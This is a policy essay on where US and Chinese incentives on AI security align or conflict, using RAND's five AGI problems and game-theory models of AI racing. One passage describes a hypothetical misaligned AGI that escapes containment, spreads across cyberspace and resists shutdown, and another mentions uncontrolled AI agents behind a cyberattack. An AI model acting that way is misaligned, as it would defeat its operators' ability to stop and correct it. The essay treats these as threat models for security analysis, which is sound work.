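# Where US and Chinese Incentives on AI Security Align, Conflict or Mix

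## The five security problems and the three kinds of incentive

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of national power. In July 2017 China's government published a national plan to catch up in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, according to *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a paper that the Washington research institute Brookings published during Donald Trump's first term. The second Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs US agencies to promote American AI worldwide and to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern the technology, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Both governments hope for military and economic gains. *AI and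 International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American AI company OpenAI, links such gains to a state's ability to deter enemies and project force, the resources behind its power, and its ability to understand and adapt to a changing strategic environment.

Each country also stands to suffer from the other's accidents. Software crosses borders easily, and an AI system that its American or Chinese operators cannot stop could damage networks in both countries. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, warns that harmful AI incidents may become persistent as increasingly autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) enter economic and technical systems. It argues that what a country gains from AI depends on how much benefit remains after accidents, misuse, contagion and wider disruption to society. A country could therefore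 develop the most advanced AI before its rival and still gain less than it expected. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) reports that both Washington and Beijing have recognised that AI could increase the risk of unintended military escalation, and that this common interest has sustained an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts despite little trust on either side.

Some AI dangers therefore set the two governments against each other, some threaten both, and many do a little of each. One way to sort them is to ask, for each security problem, what each government would gain from cooperating and from competing.

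Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Definitions vary, and the US government now uses the term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined the technology. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent rather than forecasting when it will arrive.

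### Mitre and Predd's five problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five hard national security problems that AGI would create, and Mitre presented it to a US Senate subcommittee the following month. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked the senators what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a forthcoming model that could produce, on demand, the equivalent of one million programmers as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. The balance between attack and defence in cyberspace could shift sharply, and trouble might also start elsewhere.

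Mitre and Predd use "wonder weapon" to mean a decisive capability that emerges suddenly and gives a first-mover advantage to whichever side reaches it before its rival. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack that leaves the enemy completely unable to retaliate in kind. Deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, so even before any strike, a government that expects to lose that ability has a reason to race for the same weapon or to stop its rival from finishing it. Mitre says the possible consequences include a disrupted military balance in key regions, proliferation and a faster technological race.

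Systemic shifts come from wide use of AGI rather than from a single invention. Mitre names several balances that could shift: between hiding forces and finding them, between precision and mass, and between centralised and decentralised command. If AGI let a navy pick out submarines in sensor data that human analysts cannot interpret, every country that relies on submarines to hide its missiles would be weaker, even though nobody had built a new weapon. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than being first to the breakthrough. CNAS gives a similar caution: a state with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes be unable to turn it into power. A government that expects a systemic shift therefore has more reason to worry about training, equipment and organisation than one that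 fears a wonder weapon and focuses on how many months it is ahead.

The problem of empowered nonexperts concerns non-state actors, which are people or groups acting for no government, such as terrorist or criminal organisations. Mitre describes AGI as a possible "malicious mentor" that could explain the specific steps towards a dangerous weapon, so that someone without training might try to create virulent malware or a weapon of mass destruction. He grants that knowing how to build such a weapon differs from building it, but argues that developments in related fields are lowering the practical barriers and that AI agents may carry out some of the tasks themselves.

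Under "artificial entities," Mitre considers an AGI autonomous enough to count as an independent actor in world affairs. He imagines a system with advanced programming ability that manages to "break out of the box" and operate across cyberspace beyond human control. Such a system could be misaligned, meaning it acts in ways inconsistent with the intentions of its designers or operators. The extreme case is loss of control, in which operators cannot promptly stop an AI system from acting against their intentions. In Mitre's version, the system's objectives give it a reason to resist shutdown.

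Instability, the last item on the list, comes from the pursuit of AGI, so it could arise even if nobody ever built it. Mitre argues that governments act on what they believe about a rival's capabilities and intentions, so a mistaken belief that the rival is close to a decisive lead could set off an arms buildup or a preemptive attack. CNAS unintentionally provides an example when it recommends that American policymakers run an exercise to work out when and how Washington might step in to prevent China from building AGI. To Washington this looks like ordinary contingency planning, but an official in Beijing who heard of it could reasonably take it as a sign that the United States was considering an attack.

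NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a later talk in which Mitre warned that progress against one of the five problems could unintentionally make another worse. For instance, tight secrecy around a leading laboratory might keep a dangerous model away from terrorists but leave the rival government guessing how near the laboratory is to AGI. Mitre also urges the US government both to look for potential pathways to a wonder weapon and to prepare for a loss of control, but the search for the weapon could intensify a race that makes a loss of control more likely.

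### Chase and Marcellino's question

Mitre and Predd wrote about American security. In an August 2025 paper, Michael Chase and William Marcellino, also of RAND, examined whether the same five problems put Washington and Beijing at odds. For each problem, they ask what pushes the two countries towards conflict, competition or cooperation. Competition, such as a race to build better models, can go on for decades without fighting, whereas an attack on a rival's data centres would be conflict. One problem may create several of these pressures at once. Fear of a wonder weapon, for example, may lead a government both to speed up its AI development and to seek talks.

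Their general position, as quoted in a RAND newsletter, is that at least some cooperation would probably leave both countries better placed to avoid bad outcomes. They think this will take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort", and they want that effort to begin now, both to prepare for cooperation where it is possible and to keep competition from leading to an avoidable war. A reader can accept their claim about incentives while doubting their claim about diplomacy, because two governments may both stand to gain from an arrangement and still fail to make one.

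The Brookings paper from Trump's first term used an older method, dividing the relationship by field into military and security affairs, trade, politics, and society. Some of the results were clear. Both countries, for example, could gain from joint work on medical diagnosis and treatment. The military category was less helpful, since Brookings found in it both the greatest risk of miscalculation and the greatest need for direct communication. To judge whether agreement on a problem is likely, a diplomat needs to know more than that it is military, including what each side wants and what each would do if the other held back.

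### Shared, opposed and mixed incentives

Two governments have a shared incentive when each does better if both cooperate and neither gains by cheating while the other cooperates. The usual candidate is keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. A group with a biological weapon could threaten people in both countries, and it is hard to see what Washington would gain by letting such a group get help from an American model while Beijing guarded its own. But in essays collected by Brookings, American and Chinese experts leave open whether coordination against non-state misuse is feasible, under what conditions, and whether coordination between two countries would be enough.

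When incentives are opposed, one side's gain is the other's loss, so no agreement leaves both better off. The contest for foreign customers comes close to this, because a country that must choose between American and Chinese suppliers can give the contract to only one of them. A Brookings article on what Xi Jinping may want from a summit notes that the United States has discouraged third countries from relying on Chinese AI hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips, by raising the risk of sanctions. But purely opposed incentives are probably rare. Brookings expects that Xi may seek a floor under the competition to keep it from escalating into a broader effort to contain China. Some such floor could also suit Washington if unlimited escalation would hurt both countries.

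Incentives are mixed when both governments prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition, but each also has a reason to compete. That reason may be temptation, if a government could gain an advantage while the other holds back, or fear, if it would willingly hold back along with its rival but dreads being the only one to do so. Where fear is the only obstacle, mixed incentives are close to shared ones, because reliable reassurance might be enough to persuade both sides to hold back.

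In September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejected a pause in AI development, in a remark quoted by the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection leaves open whether a pause by both countries would be worthwhile. But an official who only wanted to win the race could say the same thing, so the remark doesn't show whether the American incentive is mixed or opposed. RAND formally models the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of moving first and the perceived risks, which include uncontrolled AGI, misuse by nonexperts and war between great powers. The result suggests that the incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

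### Restraint and confidence-building measures

Restraint means choosing not to build, deploy or use a capability that a government could have. It is unilateral when one government holds back whatever the other does, parallel when each holds back for its own reasons, and negotiated when the two agree on it. A government practises unilateral restraint if it forbids its laboratories to release a model useful for making pathogens because it fears for its own population. If its rival does the same out of a similar fear, the restraint is parallel, even if the two governments never discuss it.

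Negotiated restraint on AI has at least one modest precedent. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Few people would dispute that need, but Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) cautions against treating the statement as an easy win, because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

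The kind of incentive suggests what kind of restraint to hope for. A shared incentive can sustain parallel restraint, since neither side gains by abandoning it. A mixed incentive usually calls for negotiation and verification (checking whether the other side keeps its commitment). Where incentives are opposed, a government may still hold back because of cost, law or conscience, but it has little reason to bargain over it. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues against relying on threats of preventive war and proposes "mutual restraint, assurance, and resilience" instead. Pairing restraint with assurance fits a mixed incentive well because each side needs reason to believe that the other is also holding back.

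Governments that will not limit themselves can still adopt confidence-building measures, which are modest steps, such as notification or a hotline, that reduce misunderstanding without restricting forces. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on experience with the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from precedent that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in attending.

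A July 2026 Brookings proposal would even exclude concessions from the dialogue at first. Technical experts from government agencies in both countries would regularly exchange information, plans and research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. Red lines and limits on model releases might be added later, after confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust, and any talks on export controls would proceed separately. This design is attractive because neither government would have to give up an advantage, but for the same reason it cannot by itself slow a race.

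### What the sorting assumes

Interests and judgements within the United States can differ, so "Washington's incentive" is a simplification. Private companies build the technology, which Mitre counts as a difficulty for the government, and a company's interest in releasing a profitable model may differ from the country's interest in safety. Advisers also disagree. In the exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, participants who thought AGI would grant a first-mover advantage advocated a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its traditional processes. The American incentive to race therefore depends partly on whose judgement prevails within the government.

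Divided governments can also send contradictory signals. Tsinghua CISS, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes that Washington has expressed strong interest in discussing the shared risks of frontier AI while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat and expanding sanctions and export controls. A unified government with a mixed incentive might do both on purpose, but the same policies could also come from a government whose departments want different things and each win some of the arguments. The two cases call for different diplomacy, and a negotiator may not be able to tell them apart from policy alone.

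The sorting also requires outsiders to read each state's interests correctly, and American analysts find China's harder to read. Tsinghua CISS acknowledges that Beijing has called for substantive technical engagement but has not yet publicly stated a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue. CNAS considered four ways of interpreting Chinese behaviour and concluded that a messy, still-developing mix of them fits best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps it never will. If that is right, describing the two states as racing to AGI overstates how much China wants it. American belief in such a race could still be dangerous, given what Mitre says about perception and instability.

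Official vocabulary is weaker evidence of a government's incentives than its policy is. China Focus interprets the US government's renaming of AI "safety" institutions as a turn away from shared vulnerability and towards competitive advantage, which it associates with the word "security". This reading has some merit but is incomplete. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS reports, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The US would have had little reason to do this if it saw AI only as a source of advantage.

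A problem's incentives can change over time, so the remaining assumption, that each problem has one fixed incentive structure, may not hold. CNAS distinguishes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. Two governments that are equally far from AGI might each accept a limit on development. Once one is a few months away, it has more to lose from the limit, and the other has more reason to demand the limit or consider sabotage.

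### Dividing a problem before sorting it

Cyber capability also breaks the assumption, even at a single point in time. It appears under three of Mitre's headings, as the wonder weapon that disarms an enemy, as the malware that a nonexpert learns to write, and as the way an AI system escapes and spreads. The underlying skill, finding and exploiting flaws in software, is much the same in all three.

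The question of whether the United States and China can cooperate on "cyber" covers three problems, and the incentives vary a good deal between them. Each government wants AI cyberweapons for itself and wants to deny them to the other, so their incentives conflict, or are mixed if both would accept joint limits. Both have reason to keep the same hacking skill from criminals who might attack hospitals or banks in either country. Neither gains from an AI agent that spreads out of control through its own networks.

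The parts remain connected even after this division. A country that warns its rival about a flaw criminals are exploiting helps the rival fix it, and so gives up any use its own military or intelligence services were making of the flaw. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers a similar problem in joint research on AI safety, which may advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or provide opportunities for harm. The size of these risks depends on the area of research, so any blanket judgement about whether safety research is safe to share would be wrong for some of it.

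In a crisis, officials may not know which part of the problem they face. RAND tested this in an exercise in which participants advised the US president after a cyberattack. They learned only after about a week of game time that investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives. Until then, a hostile government was a natural suspect. Advice to retaliate, or prepare to, suits an attack by a hostile government but could wreck the cooperation needed to deal with uncontrolled agents.

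Governments have successfully negotiated one part of a security problem separately at least once. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to rule out government-sponsored cyber espionage for commercial gain, without trying to settle espionage in general. They later persuaded the G20 and other bodies to adopt a similar understanding. Within a few years, according to a Brookings paper from Trump's first term, there were reports that China had resumed the practice.

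## Shared, opposed and mixed incentives as games

If China did resume commercial cyber espionage after promising in 2015 to stop, its leaders presumably judged that breaking the promise served their interests better than keeping it. Both governments would face the same choice under any agreement on AI. Analysts can describe that choice precisely with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They list what each government gets from every combination of choices, then check whether either could do better by changing only its own.

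The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), placed games of pure conflict at one extreme and games of pure common interest at the other. He called the games in between mixed-motive games, because the players are both partners and opponents. One of his examples is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content if the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

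Robert Jervis, a political scientist, applied this reasoning to military rivalry in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis thought it most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and when a rival cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. With AI, the two are often hard to tell apart, since a model that finds flaws in software can help to repair them or to exploit them. Jervis also listed five changes that make cooperation more likely. Four of them each alter one of the game's four payoffs: larger gains from cooperating, a smaller loss for a state that cooperates alone, a smaller reward for exploiting a cooperative rival, and greater losses from mutual hostility. The fifth is more confidence that the other side will cooperate.

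### Five games from four payoffs

Suppose each government chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, either to race or to restrain itself. It gets one of four payoffs: T (temptation) if it races alone, R (reward) if both restrain themselves, P (punishment) if both race, and S (the "sucker's payoff") if it restrains itself alone. The ranking of these payoffs determines the game. The rankings below are the usual ones, but harmony and the stag hunt can have slightly different ones.

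| Game | Order of payoffs | A government's best choice | Kind of incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Restrain, whatever the rival does | Shared |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Do what the rival does | Shared if each trusts the other, mixed if not |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race, whatever the rival does | Mixed |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Do the opposite of the rival | Mixed |
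| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race, whatever the rival does | Opposed |

Harmony needs no treaty. It is the game behind unilateral restraint, as when a government withholds a pathogen-making model for its own population's sake.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, which Jervis used. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes from which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both governments restrain themselves, and in the other, both race. Both prefer mutual restraint, so each would race only for fear that the other will. The stag hunt therefore meets the definition of a shared incentive but can still behave like a mixed one.

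Trust does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government does better by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back. Both therefore race and get P, the payoff for mutual racing, when mutual restraint would have given each the higher payoff R. To avoid this outcome, they must change the payoffs or find a way to punish cheating.

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A collision is the worst result for both, so each tries to convince the other that they will not swerve. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI safety risks based on classic games, pairs chicken with brinkmanship, the prisoner's dilemma with capability races and the stag hunt with the adoption of safe practices. These pairings are reasonable first guesses, but a capability race is a prisoner's dilemma only if each side does better by racing whatever the other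 does, and both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

Deadlock is the closest of the five games to an opposed incentive. Each government would rather both race than both stop, perhaps because it expects large benefits from AI and sees little danger. Neither has a reason to negotiate restraint, but the game is not strictly zero-sum, since both may be pleased with the race.

Scott Bessent objects to a pause on the grounds that China would not join it. His objection is consistent with a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, because in all three the best response to a rival that races is to race too.

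### A worked example with a shared loss

The numbers here are illustrative and do not estimate what either government believes. The payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 form a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing also endangers everyone, so that both sides lose an additional L whenever at least one of them races. L can stand for a small chance of a large disaster. For example, a 10 percent chance of losing 30 gives L = 3.

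| Shared loss L | T | R | P | S | Game | Restraint pays if the rival's chance of restraining is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never pays |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never pays |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −3 | Stag hunt | 50% |
| 6 | −1 | 3 | −5 | −6 | Stag hunt | 20% |

The change comes at L = 2, where racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3. Below that point, a government can know that the race is dangerous and still gain by cheating. Above it, neither government wants to cheat on a rival that restrains, but each still has to judge how likely the rival is to restrain. At L = 3, a government that restrains gains 1 if its rival also restrains (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 if the rival races (−3 instead of −2), so the rival must be at least 50% likely to restrain for restraint to be worthwhile. For any L above 2, the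 required probability is 1/(L − 1).

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, makes a similar argument based on the chance that the winner of the race loses control of its AI. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one does, it either dominates the other or loses control and brings disaster on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is low and a stag hunt when it is high. The threshold depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. For someone who considers disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of disaster.

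The post responds to Hunter Ash, who argued that a country whose rival secretly built a well-controlled AGI would be unable to hit back, so only a probability of doom "well north of 50%" could make restraint rational. The post is right that the severity of losing does not affect the crossover, because the temptation to cheat depends only on T and R. But it does affect how much trust restraint requires. In the illustration with L = 3, suppose restraining alone means subjugation, so that S falls from −3 to −7. The game is still a stag hunt, but each government now needs to think its rival at least 83 percent likely to restrain for restraint to be worthwhile. Ash's worry is therefore still a reason why two governments in a stag hunt might both race.

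However large L becomes, this example never turns into harmony. If the rival races, both countries suffer the loss anyway, and a government that holds back also loses the race. The game can change if two racers are more dangerous than one. Suppose that each racer imposes a separate loss on both countries, so that they suffer it twice when both race. With a loss of 1.5 per racer, T = 3.5, R = 3, S = −1.5 and P = −2. This is chicken, in which each government hopes to be the only one racing. With a loss of 3 per racer, the game is harmony, because joining the race would add more danger than advantage. Whether unilateral restraint makes sense therefore depends on the technology, specifically on how much danger a second reckless developer adds to the first.

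### Repeated play

Governments choose repeatedly and can base each choice on what the rival did before. The harshest rule, called a grim trigger, is to show restraint until the other side races and then race forever. A government that keeps to the agreement gets R in every round. If it cheats, it gets T once and P from then on. Restraint holds if the weight each government puts on the next round, relative to the present one, is at least (T − R)/(T − P).

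At L = 0 this minimum is 0.5. With that weight, restraint is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, or 6 in total. Cheating is also worth 6, with 5 now and small later payoffs that add up to 1. At L = 1 the minimum falls to 0.25, because the shared loss makes cheating less tempting and endless racing worse. A danger too small to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt can therefore still help sustain an agreement.

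The rule requires each side to be able to detect the other's cheating, and a false alarm leaves both with P in every later round. It also requires that neither government know which round is the last. If they knew, they would race in that round, since no punishment could follow, and then in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

AGI may provide such an ending. The weight on the next round combines a government's patience with the chance that the round happens. If both governments see a 60 percent chance that AGI arrives first and settles the contest, the weight cannot exceed 0.4, so restraint fails at L = 0 but survives at L = 1. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reports a similar effect in a model where rivals interact until AGI arrives and each may comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As they come to think AGI is near, they see less time left to punish cheating, and only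 measures that affect a country's position after AGI may still deter it. Fear of catastrophe discourages some cheating because the cheater shares the risk. But in this model, that fear is not enough to stop a government from cheating to reach AGI first. Its rival must also be able to detect the cheating.

### Relative gains

So far, each government in the example has cared only about its own payoff, but it may also want its rival to get less. If each side subtracts w times its rival's payoff from its own at L = 3, mutual restraint is worth 3 − 3w to each. A government that races alone gets 2 while its rival gets −3, so it values that result at 2 + 3w. Once w passes 1/6, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma returns even though the shared danger is as large as before. At w = 1, each government dislikes its rival's gains as much as it values its own, so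 mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth zero and the incentives are purely opposed.

Political scientists argued over how large this concern is. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), held that states refuse deals that would benefit both sides because a partner that gains more may later be a stronger enemy. He defined a state's satisfaction as its own payoff minus k times the amount by which the partner's payoff exceeds its own. This is the same adjustment on a different scale, and w = 1/6 corresponds to k = 0.2. A fairly mild dislike of falling behind can therefore undo the cooperation that a shared danger made possible.

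Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains is a strong obstacle to cooperation mainly when there are only two states. With many rivals, a state that turns down a profitable deal with one of them falls behind the others that accept such deals, so even a government focused on its rank has reason to cooperate. This gives limited reason for optimism about AI, because the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else that each may compare itself mainly with the other.

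Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states can care about relative gains without valuing them for their own sake. In his model, states want only their own prosperity, but a gap matters if the side that is ahead can use force to exploit it. The same states can cooperate when they would lose too much by fighting, but cooperation breaks down when the losses would be small enough to make force a real option.

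Powell's account suits AI security better than a single fixed w because it explains why concern about relative gains would vary from one problem to the next. If joint work on medical diagnosis helped China more than the United States, Washington would have little to fear. It would have much more to fear if China's extra gain were the ability to disable US military networks. The stag hunt also survives more rivalry when the shared danger is larger. At L = 10, w has to exceed about 0.62 before the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

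### RAND's two models of the race

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. A recent RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two identical countries that choose simultaneously between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI and gets a payoff A, while the other gets B for adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, where c represents the shared dangers of haste.

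A country that accelerates while its rival stays cautious raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the shared cost c. If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, the game has the structure of a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are then both stable, but both countries prefer mutual caution.

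If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25 (invented numbers), the premium is 2. Both countries then accelerate if c = 1, but if c = 4, each will be cautious when it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to be cautious too. The premium shrinks if being second is nearly as good as being first, or if accelerating does little to improve the odds. A government that wanted to make cooperation easier could therefore focus on the prize as well as the danger, for instance by promising to share the benefits of AGI.

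In this model, two cautious countries still develop AGI, but with less risk. The results therefore apply to how carefully the countries develop it, not to when both would agree to forgo it. The results also depend a good deal on how the model assigns the cost c. Both countries incur c if either accelerates, even if the cautious country finishes first, so caution is never the better choice against a rival that accelerates. If they incurred c only when an accelerating country finished first, caution would reduce the danger by giving the safer developer some chance of winning. With the numbers above, caution would then be each country's best choice whatever its rival did if c exceeded 8, making the game one of harmony.

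Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose a pace in successive rounds, with a probability p in each round that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, they collect returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both are cautious, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

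Suppose the premium exceeds c by 1, so that the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, caution has to earn only about 0.11 more per round than breaking away. At 50 percent, it has to earn 1 more. If the countries instead use the grim trigger and AGI is very unlikely in any given round, cooperation can last if mutual caution earns more than mutual acceleration (C > D). A cautious pace might well earn more if it avoided accidents and made customers more willing to adopt AI, but the model does not establish that it would. Even where the incentives favour cooperation, Abraham and colleagues think the two countries would need common knowledge of the risks and a way to verify each other's conduct.

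Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He also starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth. But the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, where each side undermines the other's programme as well as speeding up its own. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and the decisive weapons that a breakthrough might bring. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation can emerge only in his last extension, where both countries face existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment or proliferation.

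Repetition can sustain caution in Abraham and colleagues' model, but it worsens the rivalry in Root's. Both results are possible because a threat of retaliation works only if the injured side will still be able to carry it out. Repetition favours restraint when each round leaves the rivals roughly as strong as before. It can favour early aggression if a country that gets ahead in one round can keep the other from catching up in the next. In both models, however, a large enough danger to both countries can make cooperation possible, as L does in the worked example.

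### The objection that the payoffs are assumed

Nobody has measured what reaching AGI first would be worth to Beijing, or what Washington would lose in a disaster, so modellers have to choose the payoffs, and that choice largely determines the game. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a country 5 when neither races, 3 when it races alone and 0 when it alone holds back, and concludes that the race is a stag hunt. The worked example began with 5 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint, which made it a prisoner's dilemma. Because swapping two numbers changes the game, the payoffs need a justification from outside the table. The paper justifies its payoffs by claiming that the race carries substantial risks even for the winner.

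In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to derive the order of the payoffs from premises that supporters of a race already accept. Suppose that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. A rival about to lose the race would then have reason to fight, and the winner would hold a system powerful enough to be catastrophic if it escaped control. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. The argument works well against someone who stresses both the power of superintelligence and the importance of survival, but it is weaker against an official who expects the winner to keep control, since for that official c is small however large the prize.

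Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out much of reality and list many assumptions that could change the result. For example, the second mover might learn from the first and do better, the two countries might value the prize differently, or small accidents might provoke a public backlash that slows whichever country accelerated. They argue that a simple model gives policymakers who disagree a neutral framework for separating dangers due to the technology from dangers due to incentives that diplomacy could change. This is a fair defence of the inequality, which two officials can use to see whether they disagree about the prize, the odds or the danger. But it does not justify calling the real race a prisoner's dilemma, and the paper's title names only one of the two games the model can produce.

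Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer-reviewed, accept that the true harm from losing control of superintelligence is unknown but argue that governments act on the harm they perceive. Their model sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and lets the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence rise above it. A state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They then work out which choices are stable at different levels of perceived harm, and argue from expert statements and opinion polls that perceived harm is rising. Some of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the views of researchers and voters are only indirect evidence of what the two governments believe.

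Their model also allows for unequal rivals. If the cost is high enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and if it is somewhat lower, they pause only if they trust each other. When the cost is lower still and the two are nearly level, both race because a small sprint could decide the outcome. Under other conditions, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", the leader is confident enough to pause for safety, while the laggard uses the pause to catch up. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational.

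Equally strong rivals may still disagree about the danger. If Washington puts the shared loss in the worked example at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1, Washington is in a stag hunt and would restrain itself if it trusted China to do the same. Beijing is in a prisoner's dilemma and, if the game is played only once, will race whatever Washington does. If Washington understood this, it would race too, even though it considered the race a mistake for both countries.

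## Terrorists and criminals using AI

Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to acquire a biological weapon, even if they disagree about the danger of superintelligence. After the May 2026 summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings.

The usual argument for a shared incentive here is that AI lowers the skill needed for an attack that kills large numbers of people, and that such an attack could strike either country. Neither government can prevent it alone, because AI models and laboratory materials cross borders, so both gain by cooperating. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) similarly argues that others will find the technology easier to copy as the two powers advance it, and that the risk of misuse, though hard to eliminate, is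 easier to reduce if the two countries work together. However, the argument overlooks that two governments can both gain from safety and still disagree if one has to give up much more for it.

### How much AI helps an untrained attacker

The best public evidence on novices is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-six participants could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore did not measure how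 well the companies' safeguards worked.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

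AI users tended to get further before failing, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better models may stop giving wrong answers before they can teach someone to handle laboratory equipment.

This is weak evidence for or against the first premise. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. It also tested mid-2025 models, which developers have since surpassed. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to find or build.

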